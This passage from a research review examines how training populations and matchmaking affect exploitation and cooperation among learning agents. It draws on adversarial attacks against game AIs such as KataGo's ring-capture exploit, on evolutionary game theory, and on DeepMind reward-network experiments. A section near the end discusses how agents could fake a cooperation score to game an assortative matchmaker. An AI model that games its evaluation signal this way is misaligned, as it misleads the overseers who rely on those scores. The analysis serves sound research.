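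In Laser Tag, one of their two games, players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and a new adversary needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Against a protagonist trained with 80 opponents, an adversary needed almost twice as long, but it still succeeded. This defence also took 81 times as much computing as self-play, because the 80 opponents had to be trained as well as the protagonist.

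In the other game, two opponents gave as much protection as 16. An aggressor there has to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is defending, and Czempin and Gleave think the game allows only a few broad strategies. They suspect that the number of opponents needed depends more on the number of broad strategies than on the size of the game. If so, a league for a complicated game might not have to be enormous.

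One result in Laser Tag favours self-play. When adversaries continued training for up to 50 million steps, their average results against self-play agents got worse, while adversaries facing population-trained agents went on to win. Self-play agents varied a lot, and some were hard to attack. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an adversary against self-play agents may be less stable. Still, adversaries needed more training for a first successful attack on population-trained agents, so using a population delayed a successful attack but did not prevent one.

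Even superhuman Go programs can fail this test badly. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by self-play without a league. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that beat it by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several top programs. The original adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, yet it loses to human amateurs. KataGo easily beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

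In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three later defences: extra training on positions from the attack, nine rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Each defended program lost to freshly trained adversaries, and most of these adversaries used variations of the same attack.

The nine-round defence is the closest of these to a league. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary learned to beat the improved program. The final program beat every adversary it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, won 81% of games when the program searched moderately. That adversary won 4% when the program searched eight times as much, though another won 42% when the program searched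 far more than that. Each adversary in the nine rounds had started from the previous one, which may have kept the attacks too similar to prepare the program for a new version.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play made KataGo exploitable, because an agent that only plays its equal has little incentive to explore unusual positions. They suggest methods such as policy-space response oracles but did not test them on Go. KataGo's exploitability was a side effect of its training. Researchers deliberately trained other programs to exploit KataGo, which is the program people actually use.

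### Training an agent to exploit weak players

A player that is hard to beat may still win much less than it could against weak opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured both abilities in 1,000-round matches, using 43 programs, mostly old competition entries, some of them deliberately weak. A program that detects a pattern in its opponent's moves can win far more than random play, which earns zero.

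| Player | Average winnings per match | Loss to its worst opponent among the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, a competition winner | 288 | 4 |
| Learner trained against the population | 258 | 11 |
| Phasenbott, another entry | 232 | 112 |
| Best learner trained against a copy of itself | −1 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The learner that trained against the population exploited other programs almost as well as the competition winner did, while the one that trained against its own copy was hard to beat but won nothing from weak players. So the training opponents largely determined whether the agent learned to exploit, even though there was no selection among agents.

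Exploiting others can also leave a player exploitable. Phasenbott won a lot on average but lost heavily to one opponent. But the added weakness can be small, as it was for Greenberg. The losses in the table are probably too low for some programs, since opponents trained specifically against each of the 43 won 420 a match on average, compared with 316 for the toughest opponent already in the population.

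*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) aims to train a poker agent that exploits its opponents. The agent has a memory of previous hands, so it can adapt to how a particular opponent plays. It trains against a league of its highest-rated past versions, a more varied store of past versions, and deliberately flawed players that the researchers wrote by hand, such as one that folds almost every time and another that raises almost every time.

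The researchers tested AlphaExploitem on Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, and Kuhn poker, which has three. Against the flawed players from training, AlphaExploitem won about 1.1 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) a hand in Leduc hold'em, while an agent trained only in a league won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03, so in that game at least, league training alone taught the agent almost nothing about taking money from weak players.

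In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem did just as well against flawed players it had never played before, winning 1.16 big blinds a hand. Its winnings fell to 0.52 when the researchers hid the previous hands from it, so it had been adapting to each opponent. In Kuhn poker, its winnings against new opponents were much lower, at 0.10.

Murgoci and colleagues report that AlphaExploitem did this without losing strength against an equilibrium player. But this is a weaker test than training a new adversary against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium player but loses every round to a player that always chooses paper. Almost all the flawed test opponents also followed fixed rules, so the results are weak evidence of how AlphaExploitem would do against an opponent that pretends to have a weakness and then changes its play. Unlike AlphaStar's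 exploiters, AlphaExploitem is the agent its designers meant to use, but so far they have tested it only on simplified games.

### Racing for speed and safety

Drone racing is not quite zero-sum, because a collision can put both racers out of the race. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a league makes racers dangerous to one another. The learning agent raced against past versions of itself and a fixed pool of other policies.

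In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, drones trained alone had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, but failed to finish most of their races. The league agent averaged 4.96 seconds and had the highest completion rate of any method. Agents that trained only against their past versions averaged 5.06 seconds and completed about 80% of the course.

The variety of opponents mattered most in crowded races. Agents trained together without a league learned to avoid one another, for example by taking different lines around the track. When each raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60%. The league agent's completion rate was about 90% against three copies of itself, but dropped to 56% with eight drones on the track.

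The same policy then flew real drones against a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, it finished every time, while the champion completed 53% of the course on average. When three drones raced him at once, they completed 92% on average over four races and he completed 58%. He said falling behind early had pushed him to take risks.

The researchers write that the agents learned safe behaviour without explicit safety constraints. League training taught the agents to avoid many kinds of racer, but the reward also encouraged them to do so. Agents lost reward for flying very close to one another and for colliding, with larger penalties at higher speeds. When the researchers raised the coefficient that controls these penalties, the drones flew more safely and more slowly.

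The drones trained alone crashed far more often but also took the largest share of first places. A program that copied the agents with the most wins would have favoured them, while one that copied those with the most completed races would have favoured the league agent. The researchers did no such copying and chose the safer policy for the real drones themselves.

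## When agents could gain by cooperating, which population structures favour exploiters?

The racing league rewarded agents directly for flying carefully. Many mixed-motive games have no such reward, and an agent that takes advantage of a cooperative partner earns more. Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies spread when individuals with higher payoffs leave more copies. In its simplest models, agents don't learn. Each one always cooperates or always defects, and so do its copies. The transmission term in Price's equation is therefore zero, and only copying changes the population. Biologists built these models for animals and microbes, so applying them to a training program is an inference, even where the fit looks close.

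### Random encounters

A population is well mixed if every agent is equally likely to meet every other. Suppose that i of N agents cooperate in the donation game. No agent meets itself, so a cooperator has i − 1 cooperators among its N − 1 possible partners, while a defector has i. Their average payoffs are

cooperator: b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c

defector: bi/(N − 1)

A defector's payoff exceeds a cooperator's by c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. The defector saves the cost c. The remaining b/(N − 1) arises because a cooperator helps its own competitors, and giving b to one of its N − 1 rivals raises their average payoff by that amount. With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector's lead is about 1.1 in a population of 30 and 2 in a population of four.

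*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives the condition for selection to favour cooperation in such a population as −(N − 1)c − b > 0, which cannot hold when b and c are both positive. It can hold when b is negative, which means that an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. Biologists call this spite. Among four agents, selection favours spite if it destroys more than three points for each point the spiteful agent gives up, but among 30 agents it must destroy more than 29. A very small training population could therefore favour sabotage that a larger one would eliminate.

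### Assortment

Cooperators do better if they meet one another more often than chance would have it. Suppose the program pairs an agent with its own type with probability r and otherwise picks a partner at random from a large population, in which a share x cooperates. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector meets one with probability (1 − r)x. The gap between these is r, so the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by

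rb − c

Cooperation spreads if r is greater than c/b, which is one third when b = 3 and c = 1. The table shows the payoffs when half the population cooperates.

| r | Cooperator meets a cooperator | Defector meets a cooperator | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |
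| 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0 |

The condition rb > c has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, where r is the relatedness between the helper and the recipient. Relatedness favours cooperation because relatives tend to behave alike, and any other process that brings cooperators together would have the same effect.

Matching agents by skill, as in Capture the Flag, does not by itself make cooperators more likely to meet each other. Suppose half the agents are fast and half are slow, half of all agents cooperate, and the program always pairs agents of the same speed. If speed is unrelated to cooperativeness, r is zero and defectors keep their whole advantage. If 80% of the fast agents defect and 80% of the slow ones cooperate, cooperators meet cooperators in 68% of their games, while defectors meet cooperators in 32% of theirs. Then r is 0.36, just above the 1/3 that cooperators need to outscore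 defectors when b = 3 and c = 1.

In this example, the correlation between speed and cooperation is 0.6, and r is its square, 0.36. A correlation of 0.3 would give an r of only 0.09. Skill may also earn points directly, in which case the program could copy fast defectors for their speed. An engineer who wants assortment would do better to match agents by how cooperatively they have played, which researchers have tried with trained agents.

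### Copies that stay close to home

Assortment can arise without any sorting if each copy stays near its original, because a cooperator's neighbours are then often its relatives. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied agents on a network who each play the donation game with their k neighbours. At each step a random agent dies and is replaced by a copy of one of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. Theorists call this death-birth updating. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes it as social learning, in which a random agent decides to change its strategy and tends to copy its more successful neighbours.

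The researchers started with one cooperator among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs made no difference, its descendants would take over with probability 1/N, so selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. For large populations and weak selection, meaning that the game has only a small effect on fitness, the condition is

b/c > k

This follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector that both border the empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Neighbours often share an ancestor, so each of the cooperator's other neighbours is more likely to cooperate than each of the defector's, by 1/(k − 1). The cooperator therefore has one more cooperative neighbour on average, from which it gains b. But it loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its lead over the defector is b − kc.

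With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators have the advantage on a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where each has four. The threshold is higher if the agent that reconsiders can keep its own strategy instead of copying a neighbour's. Cooperation then needs b/c > k + 2, so cooperators lose their advantage even on the ring.

Reversing the order of birth and death removes the effect. In birth-death updating, an agent from anywhere in the population reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a random neighbour. A position can now switch strategy only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, so the outcome depends on which of those two reproduces. The cooperator still has one extra cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same help while only the cooperator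 gives up fitness to help others. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) prove in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that, when all agents have the same number of neighbours, no starting arrangement makes weak selection favour cooperation under this rule.

In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) are troubled that so much depends on whether birth or death comes first, since natural populations follow no strict order. A training program does follow one, so its designer has to account for the effect of that order.

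Whether population structure helps cooperators seems to depend on where the agents compete. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also covers rules in which fitness affects who dies. If the program picks a victim from the whole population, with weak agents more likely to be chosen, and then lets a random neighbour fill the gap, cooperators do no better than in a well-mixed population. If it picks a parent at random and the copy tends to replace one of the parent's weaker neighbours, the condition for favouring cooperators is the same as under death-birth updating. This rule and death-birth updating can both help cooperators, and under both, the program picks a location at random and the agents around it compete on fitness.

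PBT's truncation selection instead compares and copies agents across the whole population. By analogy with these models, it should not protect cooperators from exploiters, even if each agent plays only a few regular partners.

### Who plays whom, and who replaces whom

Matchmaking and copying are separate parts of a training program, and each has its own network. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, call them the interaction graph and the replacement graph. Let each agent have h partners in the game and g neighbours that can replace it, with l agents belonging to both sets. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation needs

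b/c > hg/l

Agents become more likely to share a type with their neighbours only on the replacement graph, because copies spread only along its edges. A partner who is not also a replacement neighbour is no more likely to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. Leaving out the contested place, an agent has on average l(g − 1)/g partners who are also replacement neighbours, and the probability that each shares its type is higher by 1/(g − 1). A cooperator therefore has l/g more cooperative partners than a competing defector. These extra partners add bl/g to its payoff, while cooperating subtracts hc.

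If the interaction and replacement graphs are identical, selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. On a ring where agents play their two nearest neighbours but any of the four nearest can replace them, the threshold rises from 2 to 4. If no partner is also a replacement neighbour, selection never favours cooperation in this game. *Evolutionary graph theory* (Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) shows that the population becomes essentially well mixed once the overlap is small relative to either the number of interaction partners or the number of replacement neighbours.

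Changing only the matchmaking or only the copying might therefore achieve nothing. The table applies the theory to a large population with b = 3 and c = 1, assuming death-birth updating.

| Who plays whom | Who can replace whom | Does selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Anyone | No |
| Neighbours on a ring | Anyone | No |
| Anyone | Neighbours on a ring | No |
| Neighbours on a ring | The same neighbours | Yes |

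The Capture the Flag training population resembles one in which any agent can play and replace any other, except that it matches agents by skill. To get the ring's protection against exploiters, a training program would have to limit both play and copying to the same small neighbourhoods.

### Irregular networks

Real networks rarely give everyone the same number of neighbours. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, derived a condition for any network under weak selection. They trace the ancestry of two agents back until the lines meet. The longer this takes, the less likely the two are to be of the same type. Let tₙ be the average time for agents at the two ends of a random walk of n steps. Under death-birth updating, cooperation needs

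b/c > t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

as long as t₃ is greater than t₁. A cooperator's rivals for an empty place are two steps away, on the other side of it. The cooperator receives help from agents one step away, while its rivals receive help from agents three steps away from it. It gains an advantage of b(t₃ − t₁) from having more closely related partners. It loses ct₂ because its rivals sometimes defect and save the cost.

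Small changes to a network can shift the threshold a great deal. These values are for stars with many outer members:

| Network | Benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs |
|---|---|
| One star, with everyone linked only to a hub | Cooperation never favoured |
| A star whose outer members are also linked in pairs | 8 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5 |
| Many stars with all their hubs linked | 1.5 |

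Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 members. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough. In most of the others, selection could favour spite. Cooperation generally became harder as the average number of neighbours rose, but networks with the same average could differ widely.

Strong ties between pairs helped most. In a large population where each agent has one partner with a link of weight w and four others with links of weight 1, the threshold is (w + 4)²/(w² + 4). It falls from 5 when all the links are equal to about 1.9 when the partner's link is ten times as strong. In the model, the weight determines both how often two agents play and how likely one is to replace the other, so giving each agent a regular partner in the games would reproduce only the first of these effects.

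Many training games, such as Cleanup, have more than two players. In a model of such games, *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* finds that cooperation can emerge with a lower return on contributions when groups share more members.

The formulas are less reliable when selection is strong. In simulations, Allen and colleagues found them accurate when cooperating reduced an agent's fitness by up to 2.5%. Truncation selection in PBT is much stronger, because the top fifth of agents leave two copies each on average, however small their lead. The thresholds are therefore a better guide to which designs help cooperators than to what will happen in a particular run.

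### Helping one's own competitors

Relatives that are kept together also compete with one another. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, analysed a case where this competition cancels the whole benefit of keeping them together. The population lives in patches, each with n breeding females. An altruist gives up c offspring so that the females on her patch, herself included, have b more offspring in total. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays on her patch with probability s or moves to a distant one, and the daughters on each patch compete for its n breeding places.

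For asexual females, let R be the relatedness between a mother and a random offspring born on her patch. Altruism spreads if

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R > 0

The last term is the effect of local competition. A share s of the b − c extra offspring stay where they were born and push out an equal number of others. A share s of those pushed out were also born there and have relatedness R to the altruist.

R depends on s too. Two random offspring on a patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. If not, they have relatedness R provided both mothers were born on the patch, which happens with probability s². So

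R = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)s²R

Substituting this into the condition for altruism cancels R and s, leaving b/n > c. The altruist's own share of the benefit must exceed her cost, just as it would have to among strangers.

With four females on a patch and 90% of daughters staying, relatedness (R) is about 0.64. If the extra offspring displaced no relatives, altruism would spread whenever b was more than 1.6 times c. Local competition raises that threshold to 4 times c. Reducing movement further would increase relatedness, but competition among relatives would rise to match.

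Whitlock (2011) objects that local competition exactly cancels the benefit only under restrictive conditions, one of which is that all the parents die at once. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, note that when generations overlap, selection can favour helping even if the helper has fewer offspring as a result. This may apply to PBT, where most agents survive each round of copying. The timing of help also matters. Taylor found that altruism can spread among young that help one another just before they disperse. If each female has ten offspring, for example, a helper's own share of the benefit needs to make up only a tenth of what it loses by helping.

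Hamilton's rule still works in these cases, but *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that relatedness (r) has to be measured by comparing the recipient of help with its local competitors. This suggests that, in a training population, playing with their own copies protects cooperators only if they compete for places with agents other than those copies.

### When neighbours make things worse

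In the snowdrift game, local structure can even favour exploiters. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it takes effort c, and getting home is worth b to each driver. If both shovel, they share the effort and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. When b is greater than c, a driver does better by shovelling if the other won't.

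Each type does better when it is rare, so both survive in a well-mixed population. The share of cooperators settles at 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 80% when b = 3 and c = 1. In 2004, Hauert and Doebeli put the same game on a lattice, where agents play and copy only their neighbours. Hauert (2004) explains in *Cooperation in structured populations* that this tended to reduce cooperation, although the same change helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

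When shovelling takes nearly as much effort as it is worth (b = 3, c = 2.7), a rare cooperator in a large, well-mixed population earns 0.3 a game, while defectors earn almost nothing because they nearly always meet one another. Cooperators therefore increase until they make up about 18% of the population. On a lattice with eight neighbours, a lone cooperator earns 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 in total, but it loses because it competes with those neighbours, and each of them gets 3 from it.

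In *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) simulated both games on such a lattice. A random agent compared its payoff with that of a random neighbour and, if the neighbour had done better, copied that neighbour with a probability that grew with the difference. This rule is close to a local version of PBT's binary tournament. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators formed compact clusters and survived when b was more than about 6.7 times c. In the snowdrift game, the clusters became thin and branching as shovelling took more effort. Cooperators then met defectors more often than one another, and they disappeared once c/(2b − c) rose above about 0.78, although a well-mixed population would still have kept some.

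Clustering therefore does not always reduce exploitation, and a trainer would need to know which of these games the training environment resembles. The effect also depends on which strategies the agents can use and when they update them. According to Hauert, when each agent cooperates with some probability, a lattice increases cooperation in the snowdrift game if agents update one at a time and reduces it if they all update together. PBT members update at their own pace, so the one-at-a-time result may be the relevant one for networks that choose their moves probabilistically.

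### Selection between groups

If groups compete with each other, agents can gain by making their group successful. Traulsen and Nowak modelled this in 2006 with a population of m groups that can each hold up to n agents. As Lehmann and colleagues describe the model, one agent reproduces at each step, with a chance proportional to its payoff, and the copy joins its group. When a group exceeds its limit, usually one of its members dies, but occasionally the group splits in two and eliminates another group at random. Defectors spread within each group, while groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often.

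Suppose splits are very rare and nobody changes groups. A cooperator's descendants must first take over its own group and then spread to all the others. In its own group, each cooperator is behind by c + b/(n − 1). Between groups, members of a cooperative group are ahead by b − c. Under weak selection, an advantage among M competitors counts in proportion to M − 1, so cooperation needs

(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)[c + b/(n − 1)]

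With more than two groups, this simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). The number and size of the groups make a large difference in a population of 30:

| Groups | Benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs |
|---|---|
| 10 groups of 3 | 1.4 |
| 6 groups of 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 groups of 6 | 3 |
| 3 groups of 10 | 11 |

Movement between groups makes cooperation harder. When groups are large and numerous, selection favours cooperation roughly when b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q, where λ is the migration rate and q is the probability that a full group splits. A trainer who regularly reshuffled agents among the groups could therefore undo the benefit of having groups.

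Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as distinct from kin selection. Lehmann and colleagues derived the same condition from relatedness and argue that the two are descriptions of one process. Both views make the same prediction. Lehmann and colleagues also explain why cooperation succeeds here but fails in Taylor's model, which is more useful to a trainer than the dispute is. A group that splits competes with groups from the whole population, so its members' gains don't come at the expense of their nearby relatives. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection all assume such global competition.

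Group selection does not necessarily eliminate exploiters. In the two-level model of *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive, but the emergence of cheaters can help cooperators persist in the long run and may be essential to their persistence.

In training, the closest equivalent would be to replace the worst team with a copy of the best one. If that were the only copying, a free-rider could not spread within its team, and selection would favour cooperation whenever b exceeded c. A milder change is to keep copying individual agents but give each credit for its partner's results. If fitness is an agent's own payoff plus a share α of its partner's, cooperating adds αb − c to fitness under random matching in a large population. With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation when α is more than one third, the same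 threshold as for assortment.

Ranking agents only against members of their own group favours exploiters. A defector in a group of four is then ahead by 2, however badly its group does against others. Free-riding spread among the language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* under this kind of selection.

Selecting on team fitness can still favour exploitation of outsiders. When an agent in the donation game meets a member of another team, cooperating lowers its own team's score by c and benefits only the other team. A program that copies the highest-scoring teams would therefore favour agents that help teammates and defect on everyone else, provided they can tell teammates from outsiders.

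## What happened when matchmaking and the level of selection were varied in trained populations?

In evolutionary models, exploiters lose their advantage if cooperators mostly meet one another, or if copying depends on how well a group does. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tested both ideas at DeepMind with PBT and learning agents, and is still the closest to a direct test. Earlier experiments with robots separated the two factors more cleanly, but the robots did not learn.

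### PBT with evolved social rewards

The population had 50 agents, and the program drew five at a time for games of 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, agents pick apples or clean the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and stop growing back once an area is bare. Each agent has an incentive to pick everything within reach, but a group that does so ends up with fewer apples. In both games, an agent could also tag another, in which case the tagger lost 1 point and the tagged agent lost 50.

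Each agent learned from its own points plus an extra reward, which a small "reward network" computed from the recent earnings of all five players. A player's recent earnings at step t were

eₜ = 0.975 eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

where rₜ is what the player earned at that step. Points from 27 steps ago therefore count about half as much as new ones. The network could reward an agent for other players' earnings, penalise it for them or ignore them. PBT adjusted the network's weights, so the researchers did not have to decide how much the agents should value one another's success. The extra reward did not count towards fitness, which was a running average of the points from the game itself.

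Wang and colleagues compared random matchmaking with assortative matchmaking, in which the program ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently played and grouped those of similar rank. They also tried a version in which the reward networks formed their own population and all five players in a game shared one network. The program still copied policies according to each player's own return, but it copied reward networks according to the group's total return.

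| Matchmaking | Reward network | Total return in Cleanup | Total return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | One per agent | About 0 | Somewhat above 400 |
| Assortative | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Assortative | One per agent | High | High |
| Random | One shared by the group | High | High |

In Harvest, a group gets a return of 400 when everyone picks apples as fast as possible, so plain PBT did nothing to restrain the agents. Giving each agent its own reward network helped little under random matchmaking because, as Wang and colleagues explain, these networks tended to evolve selfishly. An agent whose network makes it clean the river while others pick apples scores less than they do, so PBT is likely to overwrite it.

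It is more surprising that assortative matchmaking failed on its own, because assortment is enough in the simple models. It may have failed because these agents learned only from rewards within the current game, where cleaning earned nothing, even though cleaning got them more cooperative partners in the next one. If all the agents learned to stop cleaning, the matchmaker would have had hardly any differences to sort by. In Price's equation, the covariance is zero when the trait does not vary. Reward networks could supply lasting differences, since only PBT changed them. Wang and colleagues conclude that social rewards and assortment were both necessary, but they did not test this explanation of why assortment failed alone.

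### Why a shared reward network worked

Suppose that agents with a social reward network learn to cooperate in the donation game and agents with a selfish one learn to defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, if each agent has its own network, the selfish agent in a mixed pair earns 3 and the social one earns −1. If both players must use the same network, there are no mixed pairs, so selfish networks have no one to exploit. Two players with a social network then earn 4 in total, and two with a selfish network earn 0.

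The policies still competed on individual return. A policy that cleaned less than its groupmates probably collected more apples and left more copies. But each copy then kept learning from a reward that also valued the other players' apples. Copying may therefore have favoured exploitative policies while learning made them more cooperative. Wang and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

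The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two hidden units ended up with almost no influence, and the researchers think agents only needed to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units mattered and had opposite effects, perhaps because agents also had to keep others from taking too many apples. Harvest agents with their own reward networks tagged one another more than agents with shared ones did. Another version, which used the rewards players expected instead of those they had recently received, was less stable and generally did worse.

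Sharing the network gave all five players the same social preferences and also made selection act on the group's return. Wang and colleagues did not try giving each agent its own network and copying it according to the group's return, so their results don't show whether both changes were necessary.

### Robots that pushed tokens

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied matchmaking and the level of selection separately. They evolved the neural networks of small wheeled robots in simulation. Ten robots shared an arena with six small tokens and four large ones, which they could push to a wall for points. A single robot could move a small token and got 1 point for it. Moving a large token took at least two robots and earned 1 point for every robot on the team, including those that had not helped.

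A large token was therefore worth 10 points to the team, but a robot that left the pushing to others got the same point as the robots that pushed, and could collect small tokens meanwhile. Teams consisted either of clones or of robots no more similar to one another than to the rest of the population. The program copied robots according to either their own scores or their team's. Each of the four combinations was run 20 times, with 300 generations per run.

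| Team | Copying by | Tokens the robots favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individual score | Large |
| Clones | Team score | Large |
| Unrelated robots | Team score | Large |
| Unrelated robots | Individual score | Small |

Either making each team from clones or selecting whole teams was enough to make the robots favour large tokens. For clones, the level of selection made no difference, because every robot on a team had the same genes to pass on. This suggests that one of the two changes might have been enough in Wang and colleagues' experiment too, although their agents also learned.

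Team selection was inefficient, however, because a poor robot on a good team was as likely to be copied as its better teammates. Unrelated robots selected by team collected more large tokens than those selected individually, but their total scores were not significantly higher. When the arena held only small tokens and cooperation was unnecessary, unrelated robots selected by team did worst. The same problem could arise in a training population that copies agents by their team's results, particularly if the teams are large.

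Floreano and Keller, two of the researchers, emphasise relatedness in their review *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (2010). Under individual selection, groups of unrelated robots always came to specialise in small tokens, while clones mainly pushed large ones, to their own disadvantage. They report a similar pattern in robots that could signal where food was.

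Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) later measured how much relatedness was needed for altruism to evolve, in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They put eight robots in each group, and each robot's neural network decided whether to keep or share each food item it collected. Keeping an item gave the robot c, while sharing it gave the other seven a total of b. They varied relatedness by changing how many members of a group were clones. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b) and evolved 20 populations for each combination, always under individual selection.

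Altruism spread whenever relatedness r was greater than c/b and stayed rare when it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots shared about half the items on average, as they had at the start, but the share drifted to different levels in different populations. The rule held even though its usual derivation assumes small effects. In one set of tests, 40% of single mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. This makes the threshold more credible for training populations, where selection is also strong. But the program formed new groups from the whole population every generation, which avoided the local competition among relatives that cancels the benefit of altruism in Taylor's model.

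### Faking a cooperation score

Wang and colleagues chose the measures of cooperation used for assortative matchmaking. In Cleanup, they counted the steps on which an agent chose to clean in the last game. Cleaning works only near pollution, and McKee and colleagues show an agent in their version of the game using the action outside the river, where it contributes nothing. If the matchmaker counted such attempts, an agent could earn a high rank without helping anyone. In Harvest, agents ranked as cooperative if they earned less than the group's average, but an agent could also earn less because it was bad at finding apples or because others had tagged it.

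An agent that successfully fakes cooperation meets cooperators as often as a real cooperator does. In the donation game, it also saves c, the payoff a cooperator gives up to help its partner, each time it plays. So copying by individual payoff favours fakers over cooperators, however common fakers are, unless faking lowers an agent's payoff as much as cooperating does. The agents might not have learned to fake, because the reward for it would have come in later games. But PBT could have favoured any agent that happened to fake, since fitness averaged returns over roughly a thousand games.

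Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents in such games can't normally observe honest signals of cooperation, and they suggest studying deception next. A shared reward network avoids the problem of faked rank because it works with random matchmaking, but it relied on accurate information about every player's rewards.

Cooperators may sometimes find one another without a visible signal. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which any two individuals can leave their partners for each other if both expect to gain. Even when nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a preference for maximising the pair's total payoff can resist invasion by less efficient types, provided its holders place no value on playing with any other type. A milder preference for one's own type fails in many games, because its holders may stay in a bad match for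 fear of ending up with another type they can't recognise. The model assumes that individuals lose nothing by changing partners.

### Letting agents choose their partners

Agents can also learn whom to play. In an experiment by Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, selfish agents played a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

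| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Before each round, every agent saw what the others had done in their last game and picked one of them to play. The chosen agent could not refuse. The agents learned from their own payoffs, and the program did not copy any agents. When the program paired agents at random instead, they quickly learned to defect.

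Partner choice first increased exploitation, then reduced it. At first, the agents defected against everyone. After about 2,500 episodes (rounds of training), they had become better at picking partners who had just cooperated, and they defected against them. But being chosen more often gave these cooperators more chances to earn points, and agents gradually learned to defect against exploiters. Exploitation fell steeply from about 5,000 episodes. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at around 10,000, and after 15,000 most agents were playing tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move.

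Copying the top scorers could have interfered with this process. While tit-for-tat was spreading, the highest earners were agents that always cooperated. A tit-for-tat agent that punished a defector looked like a defector in the next round, so others avoided it. Unconditional cooperators escaped this penalty and still benefited when tit-for-tat agents punished defectors. Copying them at that stage might have replaced the tit-for-tat agents that were keeping exploiters in check.

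The result also depended on how often agents tried random actions. Agents that did so too rarely did not reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. Agents that did so more often went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives when such learning can favour cooperation. In its model, partners stay together only if both cooperate; otherwise, the agent draws a new partner at random. Let y be the probability that a given partner cooperates. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner with probability y, so the partners it keeps are more cooperative than average. Compared with defecting, cooperating raises the next partner's expected rate of cooperation by the variance of y across the population.

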